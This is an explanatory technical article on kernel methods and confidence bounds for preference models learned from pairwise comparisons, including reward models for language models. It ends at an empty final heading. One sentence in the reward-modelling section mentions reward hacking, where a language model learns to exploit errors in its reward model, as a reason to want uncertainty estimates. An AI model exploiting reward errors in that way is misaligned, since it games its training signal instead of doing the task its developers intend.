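# Uncertainty estimates for preference models learned from pairwise comparisons: kernel methods and confidence bounds

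## What does a preference model learn, and what can it be unsure about?

A preference model is a statistical model that predicts which of two options a person will prefer. It learns from pairwise labels. A person picks one of two restaurants, drug treatments or chatbot answers, and the model trains on the pair and the pick. Researchers collect picks instead of numerical scores when nobody can observe an option's value directly or when people's scores are biased. *Bandits with Preference Feedback* (Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause, 2024) gives drug testing, search engines and the fine-tuning of language models as examples.

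A preference model is trained on a finite number of labels, so its predicted win probabilities are off by an unknown amount that varies from pair to pair. Kernel methods estimate a function by using each observation to help predict the values at similar inputs, and they can bound this error for each pair.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Most of this work rests on a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every option x has a utility f(x), a number that nobody observes. The probability that a person picks x over x' depends only on the difference in utility:

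P(x preferred to x') = s(f(x) − f(x')), where s(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)).

The link function, the sigmoid s, turns a utility difference into a win probability. Two options of equal utility each win half the time, and an option whose utility is higher by 2 wins 88% of the time. The label is drawn at random with that probability, so the better option sometimes loses.

The sigmoid follows from a simple assumption about choice. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert assumes that each item has a positive strength and wins in proportion to it, so an item of strength p beats one of strength p' with probability p/(p + p'). Writing each strength as e^f and dividing the numerator and denominator by the first item's strength gives the formula above. People may not choose this way, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the model as a local approximation to a complex feedback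 process.

In language model training, f is called the reward. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. A reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, then learns to score the chosen answer above the rejected one by minimising −log s(f(chosen) − f(rejected)), averaged over the labelled pairs. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly. Errors in the reward model matter a good deal at this stage because the language model can learn to exploit them, which is known as reward hacking. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, gives reward hacking as one reason to want error estimates.

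### Only differences count

Adding 5 to every utility leaves their differences unchanged, and therefore every win probability too, so no number of pairwise labels could reveal the change. Getting definite values requires fixing the zero by convention. For example, *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) constrains the scores to sum to zero, while Pásztor and colleagues assume that the functions from which they build f average to zero.

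The arbitrary zero point of reward scores can inflate uncertainty estimates. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models on the same labels and measure how much they disagree. Suppose one model scores two answers at 1 and 3, and another scores them at 6 and 8. Both predict that the second answer wins 88% of the time, but their raw scores differ by 5. If we treated the raw ranges as intervals, 1 to 6 for the first answer and 3 to 8 for the second, we would conclude that the difference lies between −3 and 7, and the win probability between 5% and 99.9%. All of that width comes from the arbitrary zero. For this reason, *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that pulls each model's scores towards zero, and notes that practitioners often overlook this step.

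The sensible target for an uncertainty estimate is therefore the preference function h(x, x') = f(x) − f(x'), or the win probability s(h(x, x')) computed from it. Uncertainty about the reward of a single answer is meaningful only once someone has chosen a reference point.

### Two reasons for a prediction near 50%

A model may predict 50% because the two options are about equally good or because it has no relevant data. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) borrows an example from weather forecasting, in which a forecaster can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or can put it at 20% while being quite unsure of that figure for lack of data. Statisticians call the randomness of the outcome aleatoric uncertainty and the lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. For preferences, plainer terms are label noise and lack of data.

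Comparing the same pair more times reduces the uncertainty that comes from lack of data, but not the label noise. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) estimates a win probability by the share of wins and surrounds it with an interval from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of coin flips strays from its expectation. At the 95% level, the interval's half-width is √(ln 40 / 2n) after n comparisons. Five wins in ten give 0.50 ± 0.43, which rules out almost nothing, while 500 wins in 1,000 give 0.50 ± 0.04. The estimate is the same and the next label is just as unpredictable, but the 1,000 comparisons support the claim that the options are nearly equal.

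The Bradley-Terry model fully separates irreducible noise from uncertainty due to lack of data. All of the noise is in the coin flip and f is a fixed function, so, as the appendix to *RewardUQ* points out, any uncertainty about f comes from lack of data. Treating f as fixed is a modelling choice. Some researchers instead give the reward itself a random component, which flattens the sigmoid towards 50% and makes part of the uncertainty about rewards irreducible.

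### Why a lopsided comparison teaches little

How much a label reveals about the size of a utility difference depends on the slope of the link function. This slope, the link derivative, is s(a)(1 − s(a)). It is largest when the two options have equal utility and falls quickly as the difference grows.

| Utility difference | Win probability of the better option | Link derivative | 1 / link derivative | Comparisons per upset, on average |
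|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 9.5 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 | 150 | 149 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 22,000 | 22,000 |

If the difference between two options is 8, the weaker one wins about once in 3,000 comparisons; if it is 10, about once in 22,000. In either case, a hundred labels will almost certainly all favor the stronger option, so they barely help distinguish 8 from 10. But a hundred labels are easily enough to distinguish 0 from 2, because the expected number of wins for one option is about 50 if the difference is 0 and about 88 if it is 2 in that option's favor.

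Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, put this in terms of Fisher information, the standard measure of how much one can learn about a parameter from data. Each comparison contributes in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is its win probability, which is the link derivative again. They compare this to a chess world champion playing a beginner, where an observer learns little about either player's ability from the result.

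The same factor appears when we convert an error in probability into an error in utility. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, derive a bound in which the error in a reward difference grows as 1/(p(1 − p)). Near an even match, an error of 0.01 in probability means an error of about 0.04 in utility. When the utility difference is near 10, an error of up to 0.01 in probability is compatible with any difference from about 4.6 upwards.

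When a comparison is lopsided, a few straight wins establish which option is better, but not by how much. The better option is hard to identify when the two are nearly equal, as Busa-Fekete and colleagues stress, and when they are exactly equal, no finite number of comparisons can settle the question.

Theorists summarise how severe this problem can be with the curvature constant κ, the largest value of 1 divided by the link derivative over all possible utility differences. If differences can reach D in either direction, then κ = e^D + 2 + e^(−D), which grows exponentially, from about 9.5 for D = 2 to about 22,000 for D = 10. *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Faury, Abeille and colleagues, 2020) studies the same sigmoid in problems with yes-or-no outcomes. It gives online advertising as an ordinary case, where a click probability of one in a thousand already makes κ around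 1,000.

κ is a crude worst-case measure because a single extreme pair sets it for the whole problem, including for even matches, where the slope is 0.25. Where the sigmoid is flat, a large error in utility hardly changes the predicted probability, so the difficulty of estimating f there should matter little to anyone who only needs win probabilities. Faury and colleagues make this point against earlier analyses, which used upper and lower bounds on the slope that cannot both be attained at the same point.

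### Kernels, and how a label on one option informs about another

Counting wins works when the same pairs come up repeatedly. Sun and colleagues cite a public leaderboard that ranked 130 language models from more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average. In reward modelling, by contrast, each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so N answers come with N/2 labels, while estimating N separate scores from random pairs takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. The answers that matter most, those the language model has yet to write, have no labels. A preference model therefore has to use the labels on some answers to estimate the scores of others.

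The rule for this is a kernel k, a function that takes two options and returns their similarity. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, k(x, x') = exp(−‖x − x'‖²/ℓ²), which is 1 for identical options and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows relative to ℓ. For text, x is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a passage. In one experiment, Pásztor and colleagues represent each restaurant by 32 numbers taken from reviews. The matrix K of similarities among any set of options must be positive semidefinite, meaning that cᵀKc ≥ 0 for every vector c of weights on the options.

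From a kernel one can build functions, by placing a bump at each of several options and adding them up with weights:

f(x) = c₁k(x, x₁) + … + cₙk(x, xₙ).

The reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS, consists of all such sums and their limits. Each function in it has a norm, whose square for the sum above is cᵀKc, with K the similarity matrix of x₁, …, xₙ. The norm is large when a function takes large values or changes quickly between similar options. An inequality makes this concrete:

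|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ ‖f‖ · √(k(x, x) + k(x', x') − 2k(x, x')).

Theory in this area assumes a bound B on ‖f‖. If B = 1 and two answers have similarity 0.99, with k(x, x) = 1, their utilities can differ by at most 0.14. If annotators see a difference of 2 between them, perhaps because one answer has a wrong digit in an otherwise identical calculation, ‖f‖ must be at least 14. The bound is therefore a substantive assumption about people's preferences and the embedding, and the data don't provide a safe value for it.

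The bound B also limits κ. When k(x, x) is at most 1, the square root above is at most 2, so utilities differ by at most 2B. This makes κ at most 9.5 for B = 1 and at most 22,000 for B = 5.

### Ridge regression and the standard deviation σ

The estimation step is easiest to follow with numerical observations, as if annotators could report y = f(x) plus some noise. Kernel ridge regression picks the function that minimises

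(f(x₁) − y₁)² + … + (f(xₙ) − yₙ)² + ρ‖f‖².

The penalty ρ keeps the function from chasing noise. Although the search runs over an infinite-dimensional space, the answer is always a weighted sum of n bumps, one at each observed option: any further component would add to the norm without changing the fit. With k(x) for the list of similarities between x and the observed options, the solution is

f̂(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + ρI)⁻¹y.

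Alongside it comes a kernel standard deviation σ(x), given by

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + ρI)⁻¹k(x).

Because this formula does not include the observations y, σ depends on which options are rated but not on the ratings themselves. A planner can therefore compute σ before collecting any ratings.

With ρ = 0.1, σ is 1 everywhere before any ratings. After one rating of option x₁, σ is 0.30 at x₁, 0.88 at an option whose similarity to x₁ is 0.5, and still 1 at an option with similarity 0. Ten ratings of x₁ lower σ to 0.10 at x₁ but only to 0.87 at the option with similarity 0.5, where it would never fall below 0.866 however many times x₁ was rated. *Lack of data* therefore depends on where the data lie as well as how many there are. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues more generally that some uncertainty of this sort persists through any amount of data from the same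 source but is reduced by one observation from elsewhere.

*Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) relates σ to error in two ways. In Gaussian process regression, which treats f as random, σ(x) is the standard deviation of f(x) given the data, provided that ρ equals the noise variance. The second interpretation does not require f to be random. When the observations are free of noise and ρ is zero, σ(x) is the estimate's largest possible error at x over all functions of norm at most 1. For a function of norm at most B, the error is then at most Bσ(x). Noise adds further error, which suggests an interval of the form f̂(x) ± βσ(x), with β large enough to cover both sources of error.

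Pairwise labels are yes-or-no answers about two options, so neither formula applies directly, but the interval still has the same form. Pásztor and colleagues centre theirs on the predicted win probability, with a half-width of βσ(x, x').

### Valid and calibrated intervals

Coverage is how often intervals contain the true value. An interval is valid if its coverage is at least the stated level, and calibrated if its coverage is close to that level. A 95% interval that contains the true value 99.9% of the time is valid but poorly calibrated, and wider than it needs to be. The interval from 0 to 1 is always valid for a win probability but gives no information about its value.

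Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish coverage on average over inputs from coverage at each input. Intervals with 95% coverage on average may fail every time on some unfamiliar 5% of pairs, which are likely to be the pairs for which someone wanted an interval. Pásztor and colleagues prove a stricter guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ, their intervals hold for all pairs and all sample sizes at once.

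Machine-learning papers also call *predictions* calibrated when events with a predicted probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. Predictions can meet this standard without being informative. *RewardUQ* measures calibration on a test set that contains each pair in both orders, so a model that always predicts 50% scores perfectly. Checking whether intervals are calibrated is harder because we observe only annotators' picks, not the true win probabilities. It requires either simulated annotators with a known f or a great many labels on the same pair.

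## How does a kernel method fit pairwise labels?

The kernel k measures how similar two options are, but each label concerns a pair of options. To apply kernel regression to the labels, we need a measure of how similar two comparisons are, so that the result of A against B can inform the prediction for A against C. This measure follows from k without further choices.

### The pair kernel

Every kernel is an inner product. Each option x has a feature vector φ(x), possibly infinitely long, such that k(x, x') = φ(x)·φ(x'). The functions in the RKHS have the form f(x) = w·φ(x) for some weight vector w, and ‖f‖ is the length of the shortest w that works. The utility difference within a pair is then

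h(x, x') = w·φ(x) − w·φ(x') = w·(φ(x) − φ(x')).

So h has the same form as f and the same weights, with φ(x) − φ(x') as the feature vector of the pair. Taking the inner product of two such differences and multiplying out gives the pair kernel:

k((x₁, x₁'), (x₂, x₂')) = k(x₁, x₂) + k(x₁', x₂') − k(x₁, x₂') − k(x₁', x₂).

From here on, z stands for a pair (x, x') and k(z₁, z₂) for the pair kernel.

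Suppose three options A, B and C sit at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and the similarity between two options is k = 2^(−distance²). Neighbours then have similarity 0.5, while A and C have 0.0625. The pair kernel of (A, B) with itself is 1 + 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. For (A, B) with (A, C) it is 1 + 0.5 − 0.0625 − 0.5 = 0.9375, so a win for A over B is good evidence that A also beats C, which resembles B. For (A, B) with (B, C) it is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.0625 − 1 = −0.0625, so a win for A over B is almost no evidence about whether B beats C.

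Swapping the two options in one pair flips the sign of the pair kernel. Any function h built from the kernel therefore satisfies h(x', x) = −h(x, x'), so the predicted probabilities that x beats x' and that x' beats x add up to 1. A general-purpose kernel applied to the two options' concatenated features does not ensure this, and a model built on one could give each option a 60% chance of beating the other.

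Viljanen, Airola and Pahikkala (2020), in *Generalized vec trick for fast learning of pairwise kernel models*, call the pair kernel the ranking kernel and trace it to work by Herbrich in 2000. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, derived it using Gaussian processes. If f is a Gaussian process with covariance k, then the differences f(x) − f(x') also form a Gaussian process, whose covariance is the pair kernel. They concluded that an existing method for learning preferences with Gaussian processes was ordinary Gaussian process classification with the pair kernel.

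The pair kernel can represent only preferences that come from a utility function. The review by Viljanen and colleagues also covers an antisymmetric product kernel, k(x₁, x₂)k(x₁', x₂') − k(x₁, x₂')k(x₁', x₂), which can represent cycles where A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. But a model with cycles has no single score that ranks the options, so it provides no reward to optimise.

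### From utilities to differences and back

Pásztor and colleagues proved that, under one condition, the utility function f belongs to the RKHS of k exactly when the preference function h(x, x') = f(x) − f(x') belongs to the RKHS of the pair kernel. The two functions then have the same norm, ‖h‖ = ‖f‖, so a bound B assumed for ‖f‖ also holds for ‖h‖.

The condition is that each of the kernel's eigenfunctions averages to zero over the set of options. The eigenfunctions are the functions eᵢ in the expansion k(x, x') = Σ μᵢeᵢ(x)eᵢ(x') with positive weights μᵢ. This condition rules out constant functions, which would break the correspondence because adding a constant to f changes ‖f‖ but not h.

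The paper is wrong to describe the condition as automatic for translation-invariant kernels on symmetric domains, such as the Matérn kernels, a widely used family that allows rougher functions than the squared-exponential kernel. If every eigenfunction averaged to zero, the average of k(x, x') over all pairs of options would also be zero, but Matérn and squared-exponential kernels are positive everywhere.

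It does no harm if the kernel's eigenfunctions do not average to zero. We can centre any kernel by subtracting from k(x, x') the average similarity of x to all options and that of x' to all options, then adding back the overall average. The centred kernel meets the condition and produces exactly the same pair kernel, because every term that depends on only one option cancels. Without centring, ‖h‖ is the smallest norm of any utility function whose differences give h, so it is at most ‖f‖. A confidence bound requires only ‖h‖ ≤ B, which therefore follows from ‖f‖ ≤ B with or without centring.

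### Kernel logistic regression

Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no label y from an input by passing a fitted function through the sigmoid. In the kernel version, the fitted function comes from an RKHS. To apply it to preferences, we take the pair z as the input and the pair kernel as the kernel, and set y = 1 if the first option won and y = 0 if it lost. The estimate is the function h that minimises

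Σᵢ [−yᵢ log s(h(zᵢ)) − (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − s(h(zᵢ)))] + (λ/2)‖h‖².

The sum is the loss that language-model developers use to train reward models. The second term, with λ > 0, penalises large or rapidly varying functions and keeps the estimate finite. If A wins all ten of its comparisons with B, the sum alone has no minimum because it keeps falling as the estimated difference grows. With λ = 1 and the kernel above, the estimated difference is 1.63, which gives A a predicted win probability of 84%.

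As in ridge regression, the solution is a weighted sum with one term for each observation, a result known as the representer theorem:

h(z) = α₁k(z, z₁) + … + αₙk(z, zₙ).

In terms of utilities, f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ[k(x, xᵢ) − k(x, xᵢ')], so each comparison adds a kernel bump at one of its options and subtracts an equal one at the other. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives αᵢ = (yᵢ − pᵢ)/λ, where pᵢ is the fitted probability that the first option wins. The coefficient is near zero when the model assigns the observed label a probability near one, and its magnitude grows as that probability falls.

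Because pᵢ itself depends on α, there is no closed-form solution as there is in ridge regression. The loss is convex, though, so standard methods find the minimum. Newton's method, also known here as iteratively reweighted least squares, repeats three steps:

1. Compute the fitted probabilities pᵢ and the link derivatives wᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) at the current estimate.
2. Turn each label into a numerical target, uᵢ = h(zᵢ) + (yᵢ − pᵢ)/wᵢ.
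3. Run kernel ridge regression on the targets, with penalty λ/wᵢ for comparison i.

Suppose A wins eight of ten comparisons with B, and λ = 1. Starting from h = 0, every link derivative is 0.25, and the targets are 2 for a win and −2 for a loss, so they average 1.2. The first ridge regression estimates the utility difference at 0.86. The second gives 0.90, and further steps barely change it. The predicted win probability is then 71%, lower than the observed 80% because of the penalty.

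Each Newton step solves a system of n equations, which is slow when the number of comparisons, n, is large. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) uses gradient descent instead. This mainly requires multiplying the n × n matrix of pair-kernel values by a vector, and Viljanen and colleagues describe a faster way to do that. The matrix equals MᵀKM, where K holds the similarities between the m distinct options and each column of M holds a 1 and a −1 for the two options in one comparison. Multiplying by M, K and Mᵀ in turn takes on the order of m² + n operations instead of n². This saves a lot of computation when 100 options take part in 10,000 comparisons, but not in typical reward modelling, where each answer appears only once and m is 2n.

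### A misprint that changes the estimator

Fitting the model requires writing the penalty ‖h‖² in terms of the coefficients α. By the definition of the RKHS norm, ‖h‖² = αᵀKα, where K is now the n × n matrix of pair-kernel values. *Generalized nonparametric regression in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2026) gives the same formula for kernel estimators in general. Pásztor and colleagues and Kayal and colleagues both write the loss correctly as a function of h, but when they rewrite it in terms of α, they print αᵀα instead of αᵀKα.

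The penalties αᵀKα and αᵀα produce different estimates. The vector of fitted differences h(z₁), …, h(zₙ) can be split into components along the eigenvectors of K. A component of size c with eigenvalue μ adds c²/μ to αᵀKα and c²/μ² to αᵀα. The squared length αᵀα therefore penalizes a component too little when μ is above 1 and too much when μ is below 1.

Repeated comparisons create large eigenvalues. If A and B are compared ten times, every entry of K is 1 and the relevant eigenvalue is 10, so the squared length penalises the difference between A and B a tenth as heavily as the RKHS norm does. If A wins eight of the ten, the estimated difference is 1.31 with the squared length and 0.90 with the RKHS norm, which gives A a predicted win probability of 79% and 71% respectively. A single comparison between two options of similarity 0.99 has the opposite effect. The pair kernel of that comparison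 with itself is 0.02, so the squared length penalises the difference 50 times as heavily as the RKHS norm does.

The confidence proofs in both papers use the RKHS norm, so their guarantees apply to the αᵀKα version and not to an estimator coded from the printed formula. Kayal and colleagues report that they minimised the rewritten loss in their experiments.

When comparisons repeat, K is singular and many different vectors α give the same function, so the correct penalty does not determine a unique α. *Scalable Kernel Logistic Regression with Nyström Approximation* (2024), which applies the method to people's choices among several alternatives, shows that this ambiguity affects neither the predictions nor the loss. Penalizing the squared length of α instead would give a unique α but change the function.

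### The kernel standard deviation for a pair

The kernel standard deviation of a pair has the same form as in ridge regression, with the pair kernel in place of k and λκ in place of the penalty ρ:

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ(K + λκI)⁻¹k(z).

Here k(z) lists the pair-kernel values between z and the n observed pairs, and κ is the curvature constant.

The factor κ accounts for how little information a yes-or-no label gives about a utility difference. When the first option wins with probability p, the label has variance w = p(1 − p). The slope of the sigmoid at that point is also w, so a small increase in the utility difference raises the expected label by w times as much. To estimate the utility difference from a label, we divide by w, which changes the variance from w to w/w² = 1/w. On the utility scale, the noise variance of a label is therefore 4 for an evenly matched pair and 9.5 for a pair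 whose utilities differ by 2.

Ridge regression needs a larger penalty when observations are noisier, so each comparison has its own penalty λ/wᵢ in the Newton steps. The formula for σ replaces every 1/wᵢ with its largest possible value, κ, which treats every comparison as if it were as lopsided as the assumptions allow.

The proof of the confidence bound uses the same substitution. The curvature of the loss, which determines how tightly the data constrain the weights, is λI + Σ wᵢψᵢψᵢᵀ, where ψᵢ is the feature vector of pair i. Since each wᵢ is at least 1/κ, the curvature is at least (1/κ)(λκI + Σ ψᵢψᵢᵀ). Factoring out 1/κ multiplies λ by κ inside the bracket, and the 1/κ outside makes the multiplier β larger.

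Using κ instead of the actual link derivatives makes σ larger, often by a lot. The benefit is that σ still does not depend on the labels. It would if the formula used the wᵢ, because they are computed from the fitted probabilities.

κ must be defined over all the utility differences that can occur. Pásztor and colleagues first analyse the simpler case where every option faces the same opponent of utility zero, and there they define κ over values up to B. They keep this definition for pairs, where differences can reach 2B. For B = 1, this would give κ = 5.1 instead of the safe value of 9.5. Kayal and colleagues avoid the problem by defining κ over the full range of differences.

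### Ten comparisons of A with B

This example uses the same three options, with λ = 1 and utility differences of at most 2, so κ = 9.52. Annotators compare A with B ten times and never see C. Only the last column of the table depends on which option won, and it assumes that A won eight times.

| Pair | Pair kernel with (A, B) | σ before any comparison | σ after ten | σ in the limit of endless A–B comparisons | Predicted chance that the first option wins |
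|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, B) | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0 | 71% |
| (A, C) | 0.94 | 1.37 | 1.19 | 1.00 | 70% |
| (B, C) | −0.06 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 49% |

When all n comparisons are of (A, B), the formula reduces to

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − c² · n/(n + λκ),

where c is the pair-kernel value between z and (A, B). With n = 10 the fraction is 10/19.52, or 0.51.

For (A, B) itself, c is 1, so ten comparisons lower σ² from 1 to 0.49 and σ from 1 to 0.70. They remove only about half of the variance because the penalty, 9.52, is almost as large as the number of comparisons. If we left out κ, the penalty would be 1 and σ would fall to 0.30. If we knew that every comparison was an even match, the penalty would be 4 and σ would fall to 0.53. If we instead allow utilities anywhere between −5 and 5, κ rises to about 22,000. Ten comparisons then lower σ only to 0.9998, and lowering it to 0.70 takes about 23,000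 comparisons.

For the pair (A, C), σ starts at 1.37, higher than for the other pairs, because A and C are far apart and the kernel allows a larger difference between them. Their utility difference is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C. The comparisons narrow down the first difference but not the second, so σ falls to 1.19. More comparisons of A with B could not lower it below 1.00, because even if the first difference were known exactly, (A, C) would still be as uncertain as (B, C).

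The comparisons reduce σ² for (B, C) by only 0.002. After A's eight wins, the estimated utility of B is −0.45, and that of C drops to −0.39 because C resembles B. Since both estimates move by almost the same amount, the comparisons give almost no information about the difference between B and C.

The model gives A nearly the same chance of beating C as of beating B, although nobody has compared C with anything. Unlike the predicted probabilities, the kernel standard deviation reflects this lack of data. It is 1.19 for (A, C) and 0.70 for (A, B).

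### Fitting the labels by least squares

Before confidence bounds existed for kernel logistic methods, theorists often fitted pairwise labels by least squares, which has a closed-form solution and well-understood confidence intervals. This required stronger assumptions about preferences.

One approach keeps the pair kernel and treats each label as a noisy measurement of the utility difference. Kirschner and Krause (2021) developed it in *Bias-Robust Bayesian Optimization via Dueling Bandits*, mainly for numerical data. In one of their examples, a detector at a free-electron laser has to readjust its output range as the signal grows, which makes absolute readings unreliable. The difference between two readings is still informative, and least squares suits such data well.

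Their theory also allows yes-or-no labels, provided that the noise averages to zero. If a win is labeled 1 and a loss −1, the expected label must equal the utility difference, so the win probability must be the linear function (1 + f(x) − f(x'))/2. The Bradley-Terry model uses a sigmoid instead. Suppose that A's utility exceeds B's by 2, and B's exceeds C's by 2. Under Bradley-Terry, A beats B 88% of the time, 38 percentage points above an even match, and B beats C equally often. If the win probability were linear, these margins would add up and A would have a 126% chance of beating C, whereas the sigmoid gives 98%.

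Least squares also gives every label equal weight, although labels from even matches are much noisier than labels from lopsided ones. Kirschner and Krause acknowledge that their method does not exploit this difference in noise.

The other approach replaces the utility with the Borda score, an option's chance of beating an opponent drawn uniformly at random. If annotators compare x with random opponents, the average label is the Borda score of x. Ordinary kernel ridge regression on single options can then estimate the score without a pair kernel or a link function. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the option with the highest Borda score also has the highest utility, so the method can find the best option. In *Kernelized Offline Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Mehta, Neopane and colleagues (2023) apply this method to problems where the best choice depends on a context, such as the prompt given to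 a language model.

Mehta and colleagues' guarantee requires both the reward and the Borda function to have an RKHS norm of at most B. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't ensure this, and they concede that it is hard to derive a bound on one norm from a bound on the other. They tested the assumption on 1,000 random reward functions for each of six combinations of context and action dimensions. When the context or the action had at least three dimensions, the Borda function's norm was always smaller than the reward's. When each had one dimension, it was smaller 89% of the time, but with a one-dimensional action and no context, it was smaller only 16% of the time. The assumption looks reasonable for high-dimensional problems of the kind they simulated, but it is unreliable in the simplest case.

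Mehta and colleagues also assume that the gap in reward between the best option and any other is at most a constant L₁ times the gap in their Borda scores. The flat sigmoid is a problem here too, because it can make L₁ very large. Suppose random opponents are gibberish with utility 0, and two fluent answers have utilities 10 and 12. Both answers win almost every time, and their Borda scores differ by only about 0.00004, so L₁ must be at least 50,000. They note this difficulty themselves, saying that uniformly chosen text is likely to be gibberish and that random opponents waste comparisons.

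Even precise estimates of two options' Borda scores are not enough to determine how often one beats the other. The two fluent answers both have scores close to 1, yet the better one wins 88% of their direct comparisons. An interval around each Borda score therefore cannot replace an interval around the pair's win probability.

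## Why does the confidence bound hold?

The kernel standard deviation σ ranks pairs by how little the comparisons say about them, but a σ of 0.70 is not a margin of error on a win probability. Pásztor and colleagues derived the multiplier β that turns it into one. Write ĥ for the fitted preference function and h for the true one. If labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and ‖f‖ is at most B, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

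|s(ĥ(z)) − s(h(z))| ≤ βσ(z) for every pair z and after every number of comparisons,

where

β = 4LB + 2L√((2κ/λ)(γ + log(1/δ))).

Here L is the largest derivative of the link function, which is 1/4 for the sigmoid. The information gain γ is the maximum, over all sets of n comparisons, of half the log-determinant of I + K/(λκ). The value of β does not depend on the labels. The user chooses δ and the penalty λ, the kernel determines γ, and the assumed bound B determines κ.

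The probability is over the random labels. If we repeated the whole data collection many times with δ = 0.05, then in at least 95% of the repetitions every interval would contain the true value, for all pairs and at all stages. An ordinary 95% interval, by contrast, may miss the true value 5% of the time for each pair separately.

The proof combines Faury and colleagues' analysis of logistic regression with an inequality for sums of random vectors. It splits the error into noise and a bias from the penalty, bounds the noise, and converts the result into a bound on the error in utility, then into a bound on the error in probability.

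### Noise and bias

As before, each compared pair zᵢ has a feature vector ψᵢ, and the true preference function is h(z) = w\*·ψ(z) for a weight vector w\* of length at most B. The fit has weights ŵ. No formula gives ŵ in terms of the labels, so we cannot simply subtract w\* from it. But the gradient of the loss is zero at the fit, and this gives an equation that ŵ satisfies:

Σ s(ŵ·ψᵢ)ψᵢ + λŵ = Σ yᵢψᵢ.

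Call the left-hand side g(ŵ). Evaluating the same function at the true weights and subtracting gives

g(ŵ) − g(w\*) = Σ εᵢψᵢ − λw\*, where εᵢ = yᵢ − s(h(zᵢ)).

Each εᵢ is a label minus its true probability, so it is noise with mean zero. The term λw\* is the bias from the penalty, which pulls the fit towards zero.

In the running example, annotators compare A with B ten times, A wins eight, and λ = 1. All ten feature vectors are the same unit vector, so g is effectively a single number. Suppose the true utility difference is 0.5, which gives A a 62% chance of winning each comparison. Then g is 8 at the fitted difference and 6.7 at the true one. The gap of 1.3 is the 1.8 wins above the expected 6.2, minus a bias of 0.5.

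### Bounding the noise

The noise sum tends to be longest in directions that many comparisons share, where it grows like the square root of their number. The proof therefore uses the norm ‖v‖_{V⁻¹} = √(vᵀV⁻¹v), where V = Σ ψᵢψᵢᵀ + λκI. This norm shrinks vectors most in the directions with the most data.

Every eigenvalue of V is at least λκ, so the bias in this norm, ‖λw\*‖_{V⁻¹}, is at most λB/√(λκ) = B√(λ/κ).

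For the noise, Pásztor and colleagues use a *self-normalised* inequality, so called because V comes from the same comparisons as the noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, at all sample sizes at once,

‖Σ εᵢψᵢ‖_{V⁻¹} ≤ ½√(2γ + 2 log(1/δ)).

In *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023) give a short proof of the general result. They say that Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's 2013 thesis contains an essentially equivalent one, and that kernel researchers had largely overlooked it.

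The argument resembles a betting game. Fix a direction u and define

P(u) = exp(u·Σ εᵢψᵢ − ⅛ Σ (u·ψᵢ)²).

Before any comparisons, P(u) = 1. Given everything that happened before the label, each εᵢ has mean zero, and its two possible values are 1 apart. By Hoeffding's lemma, each comparison therefore multiplies P(u) by a factor whose expected value, given the past, is at most 1. Since P(u) is also never negative, Ville's inequality implies that the probability of it *ever* reaching 1/δ is at most δ.

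This is why the bound holds at all sample sizes, and why it still holds when earlier labels influence which pair comes next. The gambler may use past results to choose each bet, as long as no bet is favourable.

We do not know in advance in which direction the noise will turn out largest. The *method of mixtures* gets round this by spreading the gambler's initial stake over all directions, with Gaussian weights. The combined fortune still never gets a favourable bet, and it has a closed form:

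exp(2‖Σ εᵢψᵢ‖²_{V⁻¹}) / √det(I + K/(λκ)).

By Ville's inequality, this supermartingale stays below 1/δ at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. Taking logarithms gives the bound on the noise, where γ comes from the determinant. The determinant grows as the comparisons cover more directions, so the bound allows for more noise.

In an infinite-dimensional space, no Gaussian distribution has equal variance in every direction. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore apply the argument to the first N coordinates and let N grow.

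Pásztor and colleagues restate the inequality for noise that is independent and identically distributed. Label noise is not identically distributed, because its variance is 0.25 for an even match and 0.10 when the utilities differ by 2. The version by Whitehouse and colleagues does not require identical distributions, so the proof still works.

The inequality uses the determinant for the comparisons actually made. The theorem takes the maximum over all possible comparisons, which makes β computable in advance but larger than necessary. *A dimension-free Bernstein-type inequality for self-normalised martingales* (Akhavan, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) states the inequality with the observed value, and the confidence bound remains valid when that value replaces γ.

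Adding the bias gives

‖g(ŵ) − g(w\*)‖_{V⁻¹} ≤ ½√(2γ + 2 log(1/δ)) + B√(λ/κ).

In the example, with κ = 9.52, B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 1.62. The actual value is 0.29.

### From gradients to probabilities

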